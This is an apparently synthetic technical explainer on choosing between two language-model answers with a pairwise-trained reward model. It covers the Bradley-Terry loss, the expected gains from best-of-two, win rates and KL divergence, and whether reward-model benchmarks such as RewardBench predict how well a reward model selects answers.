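# Choosing Between Two AI Answers with a Reward Model Trained on Pairwise Preferences

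## How does a reward model choose between two answers?

Best-of-two selection is a way to get better answers from a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) without retraining it. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, a second model called a reward model gives each answer a numerical score, and the software keeps the answer with the higher score. Engineers usually train the reward model on records of which of two answers people preferred.

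Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training models from human feedback, gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose a reward model gives the first answer a score of 2.0 and the second 1.2 (illustrative numbers). The user sees only the first answer, because its score is higher. The scores themselves need more explanation, because no person ever gave an answer a score of 2.0.

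### Two answers and a label

The model that writes the answers is called the generator. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. This random drawing is called sampling, and it makes two runs on the same prompt soon diverge. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ. When the temperature is near zero, the generator almost always picks the most likely token, so the two answers are nearly identical and there is little to choose between. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) chose a temperature of 0.8 for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browses the web to answer questions.

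Preference data comes from showing such pairs to people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Training uses the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. These don't show whether the annotator chose GPT-4's answer for the name or for its longer, more careful wording, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models do rely on features such as length and formatting.

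The usual reason for collecting comparisons, rather than having annotators write ideal answers or give scores, is that people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one. Lambert repeats this reason in *Lecture 8*. Some interfaces let annotators record more than which answer they prefer. Anthropic's early work, for example, used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. But almost everyone reduces these ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

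Preference labels are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They gave the labellers detailed instructions and a shared chat room, but the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. One hard case was a post about anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. The first summary covered most of the post but got a detail wrong, and the second was accurate but missed the general point. Four labellers picked the first and three picked the second. With data like this, it makes sense to predict how often people will prefer an answer rather than assume there is a fixed verdict.

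### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to do that is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network naturally outputs any number, positive or negative, so Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, follows the usual step of writing each strength as p = exp(r), where r is an unrestricted score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) then gives

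P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The two scores enter only through their difference, the score gap. For the two sky answers the gap is 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. So the model predicts that people like the original labellers would prefer the Rayleigh answer in roughly 69 comparisons out of 100. It is easy to misread this as a 69% chance that the answer is correct. Nothing in the derivation mentions correctness, and it enters only so far as the labellers noticed it and cared.

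This model works well for ranking sports teams because each team plays many times, but it is an odd fit for AI answers. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) contrast using it to rank chatbots with using it to score answers. On a public chatbot leaderboard, 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. A single answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate its strength separately. The answers that matter are also new ones that nobody has compared with anything.

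Statisticians solved a version of this problem in the 1970s by computing an item's strength from its features, so that even a team with no record could get a score. A reward model similarly computes an answer's score from its text. To build one, engineers take a trained language model and replace its output layer with a small linear layer that turns the network's internal vector at the last token into one number. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, that vector has 4,096 entries. Liu and colleagues show that if the vectors stayed fixed, fitting the scores would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' vectors. In practice, engineers adjust the whole network, so the vectors change during training.

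Training looks for the network weights under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns this into a loss to minimise, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the annotator chose the Rayleigh answer, the loss on that pair is 0.37. If the annotator chose the other answer, the gap from chosen to rejected is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. Nakano and colleagues treated a tie as a label of 50% for each answer, so the loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal.

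The gradient is simple. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(gap)) with respect to the chosen answer's score and +(1 − σ(gap)) with respect to the rejected one's. Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force, and the force depends on how wrong the prediction was:

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Loss | Push on each score |
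|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit hard-example mining, because pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to training, which concentrates on the rest.

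Because the same weights produce both scores, training on one pair can move both scores in the same direction. A small training step is sure to widen the pair's gap, but both scores may rise or both may fall. The shared weights also affect the size of the step. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *When Distance Distracts* that, among pairs with the same prediction error, the update grows with the distance between the two answers' internal vectors. When the network represents two answers almost identically, their gradients nearly cancel and the pair changes the weights little, even if the model ranks the answers wrongly. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest vectors and the weakest updates. Reweighting pairs to undo the effect raised accuracy in that category by more than five percentage points. This matters for best-of-two because two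 samples from one generator can easily be identical except for a single wrong step.

### What the scores leave open

Take any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt x alone, and add it to the scores of both answers. The gap becomes

(r(chosen) + c(x)) − (r(rejected) + c(x)) = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

which is the gap from before. The predicted preference, the loss and the gradient with respect to each score all stay the same. So does the choice: 102.0 against 101.2 picks the same sky answer as 2.0 against 1.2, with the same 0.69. The constant can also be different for every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, puts the point as a matter of supervision: the training signal covers only differences between rewards. More data would not help. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, note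 that even an infinite number of comparisons would leave the constant open.

A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues made scores easier to read by shifting their finished reward model so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but a single shift for the whole model cannot determine a separate constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise* that every best-of-n choice stays the same, and so does pair accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. The constants become a problem when someone compares scores from different prompts.

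Doubling the scores, by contrast, gives 4.0 and 2.4, a gap of 1.6 and a predicted preference of 0.83. This changes the loss, so the training data help determine the scale, but the choice stays the same, as it does under any transformation that keeps the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue from this that if the only goal is to pick the better answer, the scores need to be in the right order but the probabilities need not be accurate. The Bradley-Terry model is then one option among several. An ordinary classifier that learns to tell winning answers from losing ones, looking at each separately, could also supply the scores. That seems correct for picking an answer, but the right order is not enough when someone wants to use the size of the gap, for instance to decide whether a choice is too close to trust.

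### Scoring answers singly or as a pair

Everything so far concerns a single-answer model, which takes in the prompt and one answer and returns a score without any access to the other candidate. The comparison happens afterwards, by subtraction. A pair model takes in the prompt and both answers as one sequence and returns a single number for how strongly it favours the first over the second. Xu and colleagues set the two side by side. The loss has the same form, with the pair model's output in place of the score gap:

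loss = −log σ(p(prompt, chosen, rejected))

The pair model estimates the gap directly, so no constant is left over, which is one reason Xu and colleagues based their measure of uncertainty on it. A pair model can also represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Single scores cannot, because they always rank the answers in a single order. Lambert lists such cycles among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a single reward number. A choice between only two candidates cannot involve a cycle, so the practical advantage there is that the network can compare one answer's third step with the other's.

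A drawback of pair models is that they can learn to favour whichever answer comes first. A single-answer model avoids this because it subtracts one answer's score from the other's, so swapping the answers changes only the sign of the gap. Xu and colleagues counter the order bias by training the pair model on every pair twice, once in each order, with the label flipped to match. Pair models also need more computation for larger pools. Scoring 64 answers singly takes 64 passes through the network, while comparing every pair takes 2,016. The difference hardly matters for two answers.

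A judge model also takes both answers as input, but it is a language model that generates its verdict as text, often after some written reasoning. This makes it slower than either kind of reward model.

### Best-of-two and best-of-n

With a single-answer reward model, best-of-two runs as follows:

1. Draw two answers to the prompt from the generator, independently and at a temperature above zero.
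2. Run the reward model on the prompt with the first answer, then on the prompt with the second.
3. Keep the answer with the higher score and discard the other.

Best-of-n is the same procedure with n answers instead of two. Neither version changes the generator. The extra computation happens at the time of use, when the system must generate and score n answers for each one it shows the user.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used best-of-n mainly to test measures of summary quality. From pools of up to 2,048 summaries, they picked the one that scored highest on a measure and asked people whether the result had improved. They tested their reward models this way, along with ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap. They called the method inefficient but liked its simplicity. A year later, Nakano and colleagues, also at OpenAI, built best-of-n into a web-browsing system that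 wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on the size of the model, and returned the one with the highest score. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. The figure was 58% for reinforcement learning against a reward model, which retrains the generator to earn higher scores.

The most direct use of a reward model's choice is to serve the better answer. Developers also use it to filter training data. They draw several answers per prompt, keep the top-scoring one and fine-tune the generator on the answers they kept. Lambert calls this rejection sampling, and Meta used it for Llama 2 Chat. Nakano and colleagues used the same name for plain best-of-n, so the term may have a different meaning in older papers. Developers can also keep both answers, label the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and add the pair to the preference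 data for training another model, without a person comparing the two. A wrong choice then does more damage than one bad reply, because it becomes a training label. Lambert reports that many developers now use a judge model for this labelling instead.

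## How much can choosing the better of two answers gain?

Suppose a generator gets a certain maths problem right half the time. If it answers twice, at least one answer will be right 75% of the time, so a perfect chooser would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. A real reward model makes mistakes, so it gains less. On some prompts it picks the worse answer more than half the time, and the user would do better with a single answer.

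### Tasks with right and wrong answers

Let p be the chance that a single answer to the prompt is correct. Two independent answers then come out in one of three ways:

| Outcome | Probability | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | p² | 1 |
| One correct, one wrong | 2p(1 − p) | a |
| Both wrong | (1 − p)² | 0 |

The reward model affects the result only in the middle row, the mixed pair. The letter a stands for its pair accuracy there, meaning the chance that it scores the correct answer higher, with a tie counting as half. Multiplying along each row and adding up gives

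success rate = p² + 2p(1 − p)a

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, calculate this sum for pools of any size, with one term for each possible number of correct answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reaches the same result by comparing scores. Each of the two answers is correct with probability p. A correct answer outscores another correct answer half the time and a wrong one with probability a. Adding the two answers' chances of being both correct and chosen gives 2p × (p/2 + (1 − p)a), the probability that the chosen answer is correct.

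A single answer succeeds with probability p. Since p² − p = −p(1 − p), subtracting p leaves

gain = p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

With p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the success rate is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, against 0.75 for a perfect chooser. With a = 0.45 it is 0.475, so choosing loses 2.5 points. The gains in percentage points for other values are:

| Generator's success rate p | a = 0.45 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
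|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | +5.0 | +15.0 | +25.0 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | −2.1 | +4.2 | +12.6 | +21.0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | −0.9 | +1.8 | +5.4 | +9.0 |

Whether a second candidate helps or hurts depends only on a, the probability that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Yano and colleagues write that going from one candidate to two helps on a prompt exactly when this probability is above one half. The generator's success rate affects only the size of the gain or loss, because it determines how often one answer is correct and the other is wrong.

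The last row gives a gain of 5.4 points for both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, but this removes a much larger share of the errors when p = 0.9. The error rate then falls from 10% to 4.6%, a drop of more than half. At p = 0.1 it falls from 90% to 84.6%, which few users would notice.

Suppose the scores of correct answers to a prompt follow one normal distribution (a bell curve) and those of wrong answers follow another. If the two curves are equally wide and the correct answers score one standard deviation higher on average, a is about 0.76. If the wrong answers' scores have twice the standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, a drops to about 0.67. With two candidates, a wider spread can't push a below one half as long as the correct answers have the higher mean, but in a large pool it can outweigh the difference in means. Yano and colleagues scored answers to mathematics and programming problems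 and found that wrong answers had the higher mean score on about 11% of problem instances. If the scores on those problems are close to normal, choosing the higher-scoring of two answers gives a correct answer less often than generating just one.

### Why an average over prompts can mislead

The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and both p and a vary between prompts. Take a made-up workload that is half easy prompts and half hard ones:

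| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's success rate p | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Pair accuracy a | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Share of pairs that are mixed | 9.5% | 50% |
| Success with one answer | 95% | 50% |
| Success with best-of-two | 99.3% | 45% |

Choosing with the reward model lowers overall success slightly, from 72.5% to 72.1%, even though its mean pair accuracy is 0.675. The model is excellent on the easy prompts, but its choice rarely matters there because both answers are usually right. The hard prompts supply 84% of the mixed pairs, in which one answer is right and the other wrong. When every mixed pair counts equally, accuracy is 0.488, slightly worse than choosing at random, which explains the small loss. Predicting the gain or loss therefore requires weighting each prompt's accuracy by how often it produces a mixed pair.

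Averaging the generator's success rate causes a similar problem. A generator could score 50% on a test by always solving half the problems and never solving the rest. It would produce no mixed pairs, so even a perfect chooser would gain nothing. Real generators show this pattern to a lesser degree. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time, but almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If every problem had a 27% success rate, 39% of pairs would be mixed. Because the model almost never solves those 44, the share can't be much above 32%, even if the other 84 are equally hard.

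Some evaluations leave out prompts where the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, because the choice between them can't affect accuracy. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) draws 32 answers per prompt and reports selection accuracy only on the prompts that remain. That is sensible for choosing among 32 answers, but it gives prompts the wrong weights for choosing between two. A prompt with p = 0.95 has about an 81% chance of producing both correct and wrong answers in a pool of 32, so it counts nearly as much as a prompt with p = 0.5. With only two answers, it produces one correct and one wrong less than a fifth as often as the p = 0.5 prompt does.

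Published figures can also combine scores from different prompts. Researchers often report AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. If both examples are answers to the same prompt, and positive means correct, AUROC equals a. If they come from different prompts, a model can also raise its AUROC by scoring answers to easy prompts higher, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to one prompt. For a language model that scores proposed fixes to real software bugs, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 across all tasks together and 0.75 within a task. For a prompt with p = 0.5, using 0.79 as a would predict a gain of 14.5 points instead of 12.5.

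The error can be larger on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the accuracy of judge models depends on how hard the question is. Iyengar used average judge accuracy to predict the gain from asking for nine verdicts per answer instead of one. For four candidates, the predicted gain was 3.7 points, but the actual gain was 1.2. Keeping each question's answers together with the judges' verdicts on them gave the right prediction.

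### When quality is a matter of degree

Many requests have no single right answer. A summary or a piece of advice can be slightly better or much better than another, so the question is how much average quality rises. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answer qualities as independent draws from a normal distribution. Let s be its standard deviation, which describes how much the answers to a prompt vary in quality. The gap between two such answers averages 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. The better answer is half that gap above the midpoint of the two, and the midpoint is on average just the generator's usual quality. A perfect chooser therefore gains

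s/√π ≈ 0.56s

If people rate answers out of ten and the standard deviation is one point, the gain is a little over half a point.

The quality of real answers may not follow a bell curve. Across all distributions, the largest possible gain is about 0.58 standard deviations, only slightly above the bell curve's 0.56, but the gain can also be far smaller. If one answer in a hundred is excellent and the rest are equally mediocre, two draws will usually both be mediocre, and a perfect chooser gains only 0.1 standard deviations on average.

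For an imperfect reward model, the expected gain in standard deviations of quality is 0.56 times the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. The chosen answer's score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, an answer that scores one standard deviation higher is on average only half a standard deviation better in quality, so the expected gain is 0.28. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive this proportionality for best-of-n in general, assuming a roughly linear relation between score and quality. If the correlation is zero, there is no expected gain, and if it is negative, selection makes answers worse on average.

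If score and quality are both normally distributed, a pair accuracy of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between them, and the gain is 0.46 standard deviations, roughly four fifths of the ideal. On right-or-wrong tasks, the same pair accuracy gave only three fifths of the ideal gain (15 points out of 25), because every mistake on a mixed pair selects a wrong answer over a correct one. When quality is a matter of degree, most mistakes happen on close pairs, where the chosen answer is only slightly worse than the other.

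The reward model's scores also have to correlate with quality among the answers to each prompt. Zhang and He had a generator write titles for scholarly papers in the style of particular users, and measured quality by word overlap with the title the user had written. For a reward model trained on all users, the average correlation per user was 0.24. But for 46% of requests the correlation among the candidates was negative, and selection did no better than picking at random.

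### The win rate against a fresh answer

Standard deviations of quality are hard to measure from comparisons alone. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this often makes the win rate a more natural goal. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins against an ordinary answer from the same generator, with ties counting as half. Sriraman and Block add that a numerical "true reward" may not exist if the only evidence is comparisons.

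The ideal win rate for best-of-two against a single answer is 2/3. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose three answers are drawn, with two going to best-of-two and the third serving as the opponent. Each is equally likely to be the best of the three, so best-of-two has the best answer in two cases out of three. With n candidates, the ideal win rate is n/(n + 1). This is an upper limit because ties pull the win rate towards one half. If answers can only be good or bad, with equal probability, the win rate for best-of-two is 62.5%.

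This count assumes that the judge and the chooser rank answers the same way. If the reward model does both jobs, the win rate is 2/3 even when its scores are random numbers, so this result is not evidence of quality. When people judge, the win rate depends on how often the reward model picks the answer they prefer. A chooser that always picked the worse of the two answers would win one comparison in three. If a chooser picks the better answer with probability a, no matter how close the two are in quality, it wins (1 + a)/3 of the time, which is 60% for a = 0.8 and 50% for a coin flip.

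WebGPT's win rate with best-of-64 was 68%, well below the ideal of more than 98% for 64 candidates. A perfect chooser would achieve about 68% with only two candidates. Part of the shortfall must come from noise in the human judgements.

### How far the chosen answers depart from the generator

Selection changes which answers users see, even though the generator stays the same. According to the formula that Beirami and colleagues derive, selecting between two candidates multiplies the probability of each possible answer by twice its percentile in score. The top-scoring answer becomes twice as likely, an answer in the middle is as likely as before, and the lowest-scoring ones almost never appear.

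Choosing the better of two answers can at most double the probability of any answer. With n candidates, the probability can grow at most n times, and Sriraman and Block use this limit to bound the harm from a reward model's mistakes. For example, if one answer in a thousand contains a trick that makes the reward model wrongly score it above all others, best-of-two would show such an answer to about two users in a thousand.

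A common summary of the whole change is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of those multipliers over the chosen answers. Researchers watch it because a small value suggests that the generator's other abilities are largely intact. For years they used the formula

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

For two candidates, the formula gives log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so seeing a typical chosen answer would be only weak evidence that anyone had selected it. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the generator has a huge number of possible answers and rarely repeats itself. When repeats are common, as with a question about the capital of France, the true value is lower. In the example with two equally likely outcomes, the true value is 0.13 nats for two candidates. It never exceeds 0.69 nats however many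 candidates there are, while the formula grows without limit.

The divergence measures change, whether good or bad, so a reward model with random scores moves the answers just as far as a perfect one. But the divergence limits the possible improvement. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed quality, no method that stays within a divergence of K can gain more than s√(2K). For K = 0.19, that is 0.62 standard deviations. Choosing the better of two answers with a perfect reward model gains 0.56, about nine tenths of the limit, so a cleverer method that departs from the generator by the same amount could gain only a little more.

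### Is the second answer worth its cost?

Best-of-two doubles the compute used for generation and adds two passes through the reward model. The waiting time need not double, because the two answers can be generated in parallel. Even a perfect chooser needs more generations per correct answer, since it can't double the success rate. At p = 0.5, one correct answer takes two generations on average without selection, 2.7 with a perfect chooser and 3.1 with a = 0.8. If users can easily spot a wrong answer, giving them one answer and letting them ask again uses less compute.

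Generating a second answer makes sense when a wrong answer is expensive and hard to notice. Ignoring the cost of scoring, the gain in success rate times the value of a correct answer must exceed the price of one more generation. With a = 0.8, a correct answer must be worth at least 7 times the price of a generation at p = 0.5, and at least 19 times at p = 0.9 or p = 0.1. This condition is often met because generating a short answer costs very little compared with acting on a wrong one.

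The same money could instead pay for an answer from a stronger model. By Iyengar's estimate, one answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes as much computation as 7.8 answers from the 8-billion-parameter version on MATH, and 10.7 on a set of programming contest problems. A budget of four small-model answers therefore doesn't cover even one from the large model. Drawing three answers from the small model and choosing with a simulated checker reached 36% on MATH, compared with about 27% for a single answer. Which option is better depends on prices, though. On the programming problems, always using the strongest model was best when a token cost the same from every model, or when its price rose only with the square root of model size.

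Another way to save compute is to draw the second answer only if the first looks bad. Iyengar simulated this on the programming problems, using a small set of tests to decide whether to accept each program. Stopping at the first accepted program kept the success rate about the same and used 5 to 25% less of the budget. This is harder with a pairwise-trained reward model, because its scores include an unknown constant for each prompt, so a low score may not mean a bad answer.

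## Do benchmark scores predict which reward model chooses well?

Benchmark scores separate good reward models from bad ones fairly well, but they are a poor guide for choosing among the good ones. The gain from best-of-two depends on how often the reward model picks the correct answer when one particular generator has written one correct and one incorrect answer. Published scores usually come from other pairs, often with answers from two different models, and these pairs can be much easier to rank.

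### Where the pairs come from

*RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and reward models are scored on pair accuracy. The items cover chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. The *RewardBench* paper describes many of the differences between the two answers as subtle but checkable, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

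A benchmark needs pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and an easy way to get them is to take the two answers from different sources. A strong model's answer and a weak model's answer usually differ in vocabulary, structure and detail as well as accuracy, so a reward model can use any of these differences to rank them correctly. But two answers from the same model may differ only in one wrong step. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *RMB* that reward models choosing among several large models' answers tended to favour those from one model. That preference can raise a benchmark score, but it is useless in best-of-two, where both answers come from the same model.

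Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how the source of the training pairs affects a reward model. They trained five reward models that differed only in how many of the training pairs came from the generator, a small model called Pythia-2.8B. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A separate reward model, rather than people, labeled all the pairs.

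| Training pairs from the generator | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the generator's own pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first model would score 13 points higher than the last on a benchmark of UltraFeedback pairs, but it is the worst of the five on the generator's own answers.

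Scores can also be too high because test prompts have leaked into the training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one popular reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The answers come from 20 models and some human writers. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large reward model, scored 95.0% on RewardBench but 76.5% on RewardBench 2.

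Part of that drop comes from the format, because one wrong comparison out of three fails the whole item. A failed item can still contain up to two correct comparisons, so a best-of-four score of 70% is consistent with a pair accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%. A best-of-four score is therefore not a suitable value for a in the best-of-two formula.

The final score is the plain average of six subsets. The last column gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the 2025 paper.

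| Subset | Prompts | Source of the wrong answers | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary mistakes, plus errors a model made on request | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Ordinary answers that break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Ordinary mistakes | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Ordinary and deliberately produced answers that comply or refuse wrongly | 96.7 |
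| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | 81.2 |

The top model scores lowest on the two subsets that use only ordinary mistakes, the kind a reward model has to catch when choosing between two answers. But the subsets also differ in subject matter, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scored higher on Math (89.8) than on Focus (80.5).

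Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every right answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If a reward model strongly prefers "red" to "green", best-of-two still returns a correct answer, but the large score gap would mislead anyone who used it as a measure of confidence.

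The Skywork model's average was 84.1, and *Skill-RM* (2026) still lists it first among the single-answer reward models in its comparison. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 90.7 for a judge system that reads both answers, writes criteria about their differences and compares them. The same system scores 86.1 when it grades answers one at a time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a catalogue page with results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. Averages from different papers aren't always comparable because some papers, such as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), leave out Ties.

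### How well the scores predict selection

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against best-of-n results. They drew 16 answers per prompt from one generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests that included maths, code, factual questions and chat. For each prompt, each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87.

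The Factuality subset was the best single predictor, and the Math subset was especially good at predicting results in maths and coding. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. Results on those two tests also correlate less with those on the other tests. The Focus and Ties subsets were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures the skills they cover.

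The correlation of 0.87 is high partly because the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent. A developer usually compares a few strong models. If their benchmark scores are only a third as spread out, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.5. The experiment also used 16 candidates, so it doesn't directly measure how well the scores predict a choice between two.

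Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, give an example where the benchmark order was wrong. They trained two reward models on the same data from the same 8-billion-parameter base model. One was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the other, PaTaRM, writes criteria and grades each answer against them. The Bradley-Terry model led on RewardBench, 86.3 to 84.3. Both then chose among eight answers from a smaller generator, Qwen3-4B:

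| Method of choosing | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval prompts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2% | 66.5% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 14.7% | 76.5% |
| PaTaRM | 20.0% | 78.6% |

The Bradley-Terry model gained ten points on instructions that a program can check, but almost nothing on AlpacaEval, a general chat test judged by a language model. No overall benchmark score could predict both results. PaTaRM did score higher on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers.

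The pool of answers also affects the gain. In tests on image captions and questions about images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that a scorer's benchmark accuracy did not predict its best-of-n gain. A smaller scorer beat a larger one by 3.6 points, although the larger one did better on the benchmark. The gain depended on whether the generator's most common answer was already reliable.

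### Testing on one generator's samples

Two benchmarks from 2024 had already moved closer to real selection. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, took 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and sampled 32 answers to each from one of four models. Some of the resulting accuracies are far below the same models' RewardBench scores, which Jian and colleagues list:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pairs from one generator |
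|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 56% |

The second column averages five tests. The smaller Skywork model reached 70% on MATH but only 52% on programming problems, barely better than chance. For a prompt that the generator solves half the time, best-of-two would gain 21 points at a pair accuracy of 92.5%, but only 5.5 points at 61%. Some of the difference between the columns probably comes from different subjects and possible leaks into the training data, rather than from the source of the pairs.

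Frick and colleagues also collected 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from 20 chatbots. On the hard prompts, a baseline that picks the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the votes, while the larger Skywork model agreed with 56.6%. On the pairs with right and wrong answers, the length baseline scored 46%. A benchmark of human votes and a benchmark of correct answers can therefore rank reward models differently.

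To see which measures predict practical results, researchers had nine reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices using DPO, a method that learns directly from chosen and rejected answers. People then compared the resulting chatbots in 12,190 blind votes.

Accuracy on individual human-labelled pairs was the best predictor of how popular the retrained chatbots were. Whether a reward model ranked the 20 chatbots in the right overall order had almost no predictive value, probably because averaging over many answers hides mistakes on single ones. A reward model's score in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average score. These results are useful evidence about which measures to trust, but they come from only nine reward models, and the popularity of a retrained chatbot isn't the same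 as the quality of the answers the reward model selected.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models choose between answers. Their benchmark covers 49 kinds of request, with answers from 14 models graded by GPT-4. It includes ordinary pairs and longer lists in which the reward model must place a winner above every loser. They then had reward models choose among five answers, which came from one generator in some tests and from five small models in others. Accuracy on the lists generally predicted the results of these tests better than accuracy on pairs did, and RewardBench scores predicted them poorly.

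Lists still aren't the better test for best-of-two, because a list resembles a choice among five and the actual task is choosing between two. The problem with the study's pairs is that the researchers deliberately favoured pairs whose answers came from different models. GPT-4's labels also agreed with human annotators only about 75% of the time on helpfulness. Newer benchmarks such as *RMGAP* (2026) report both pair accuracy and best-of-four accuracy.

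### What perfect accuracy guarantees

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n. Such a model ranks all answers in their true order, so its top-scoring candidate is always the best one available.

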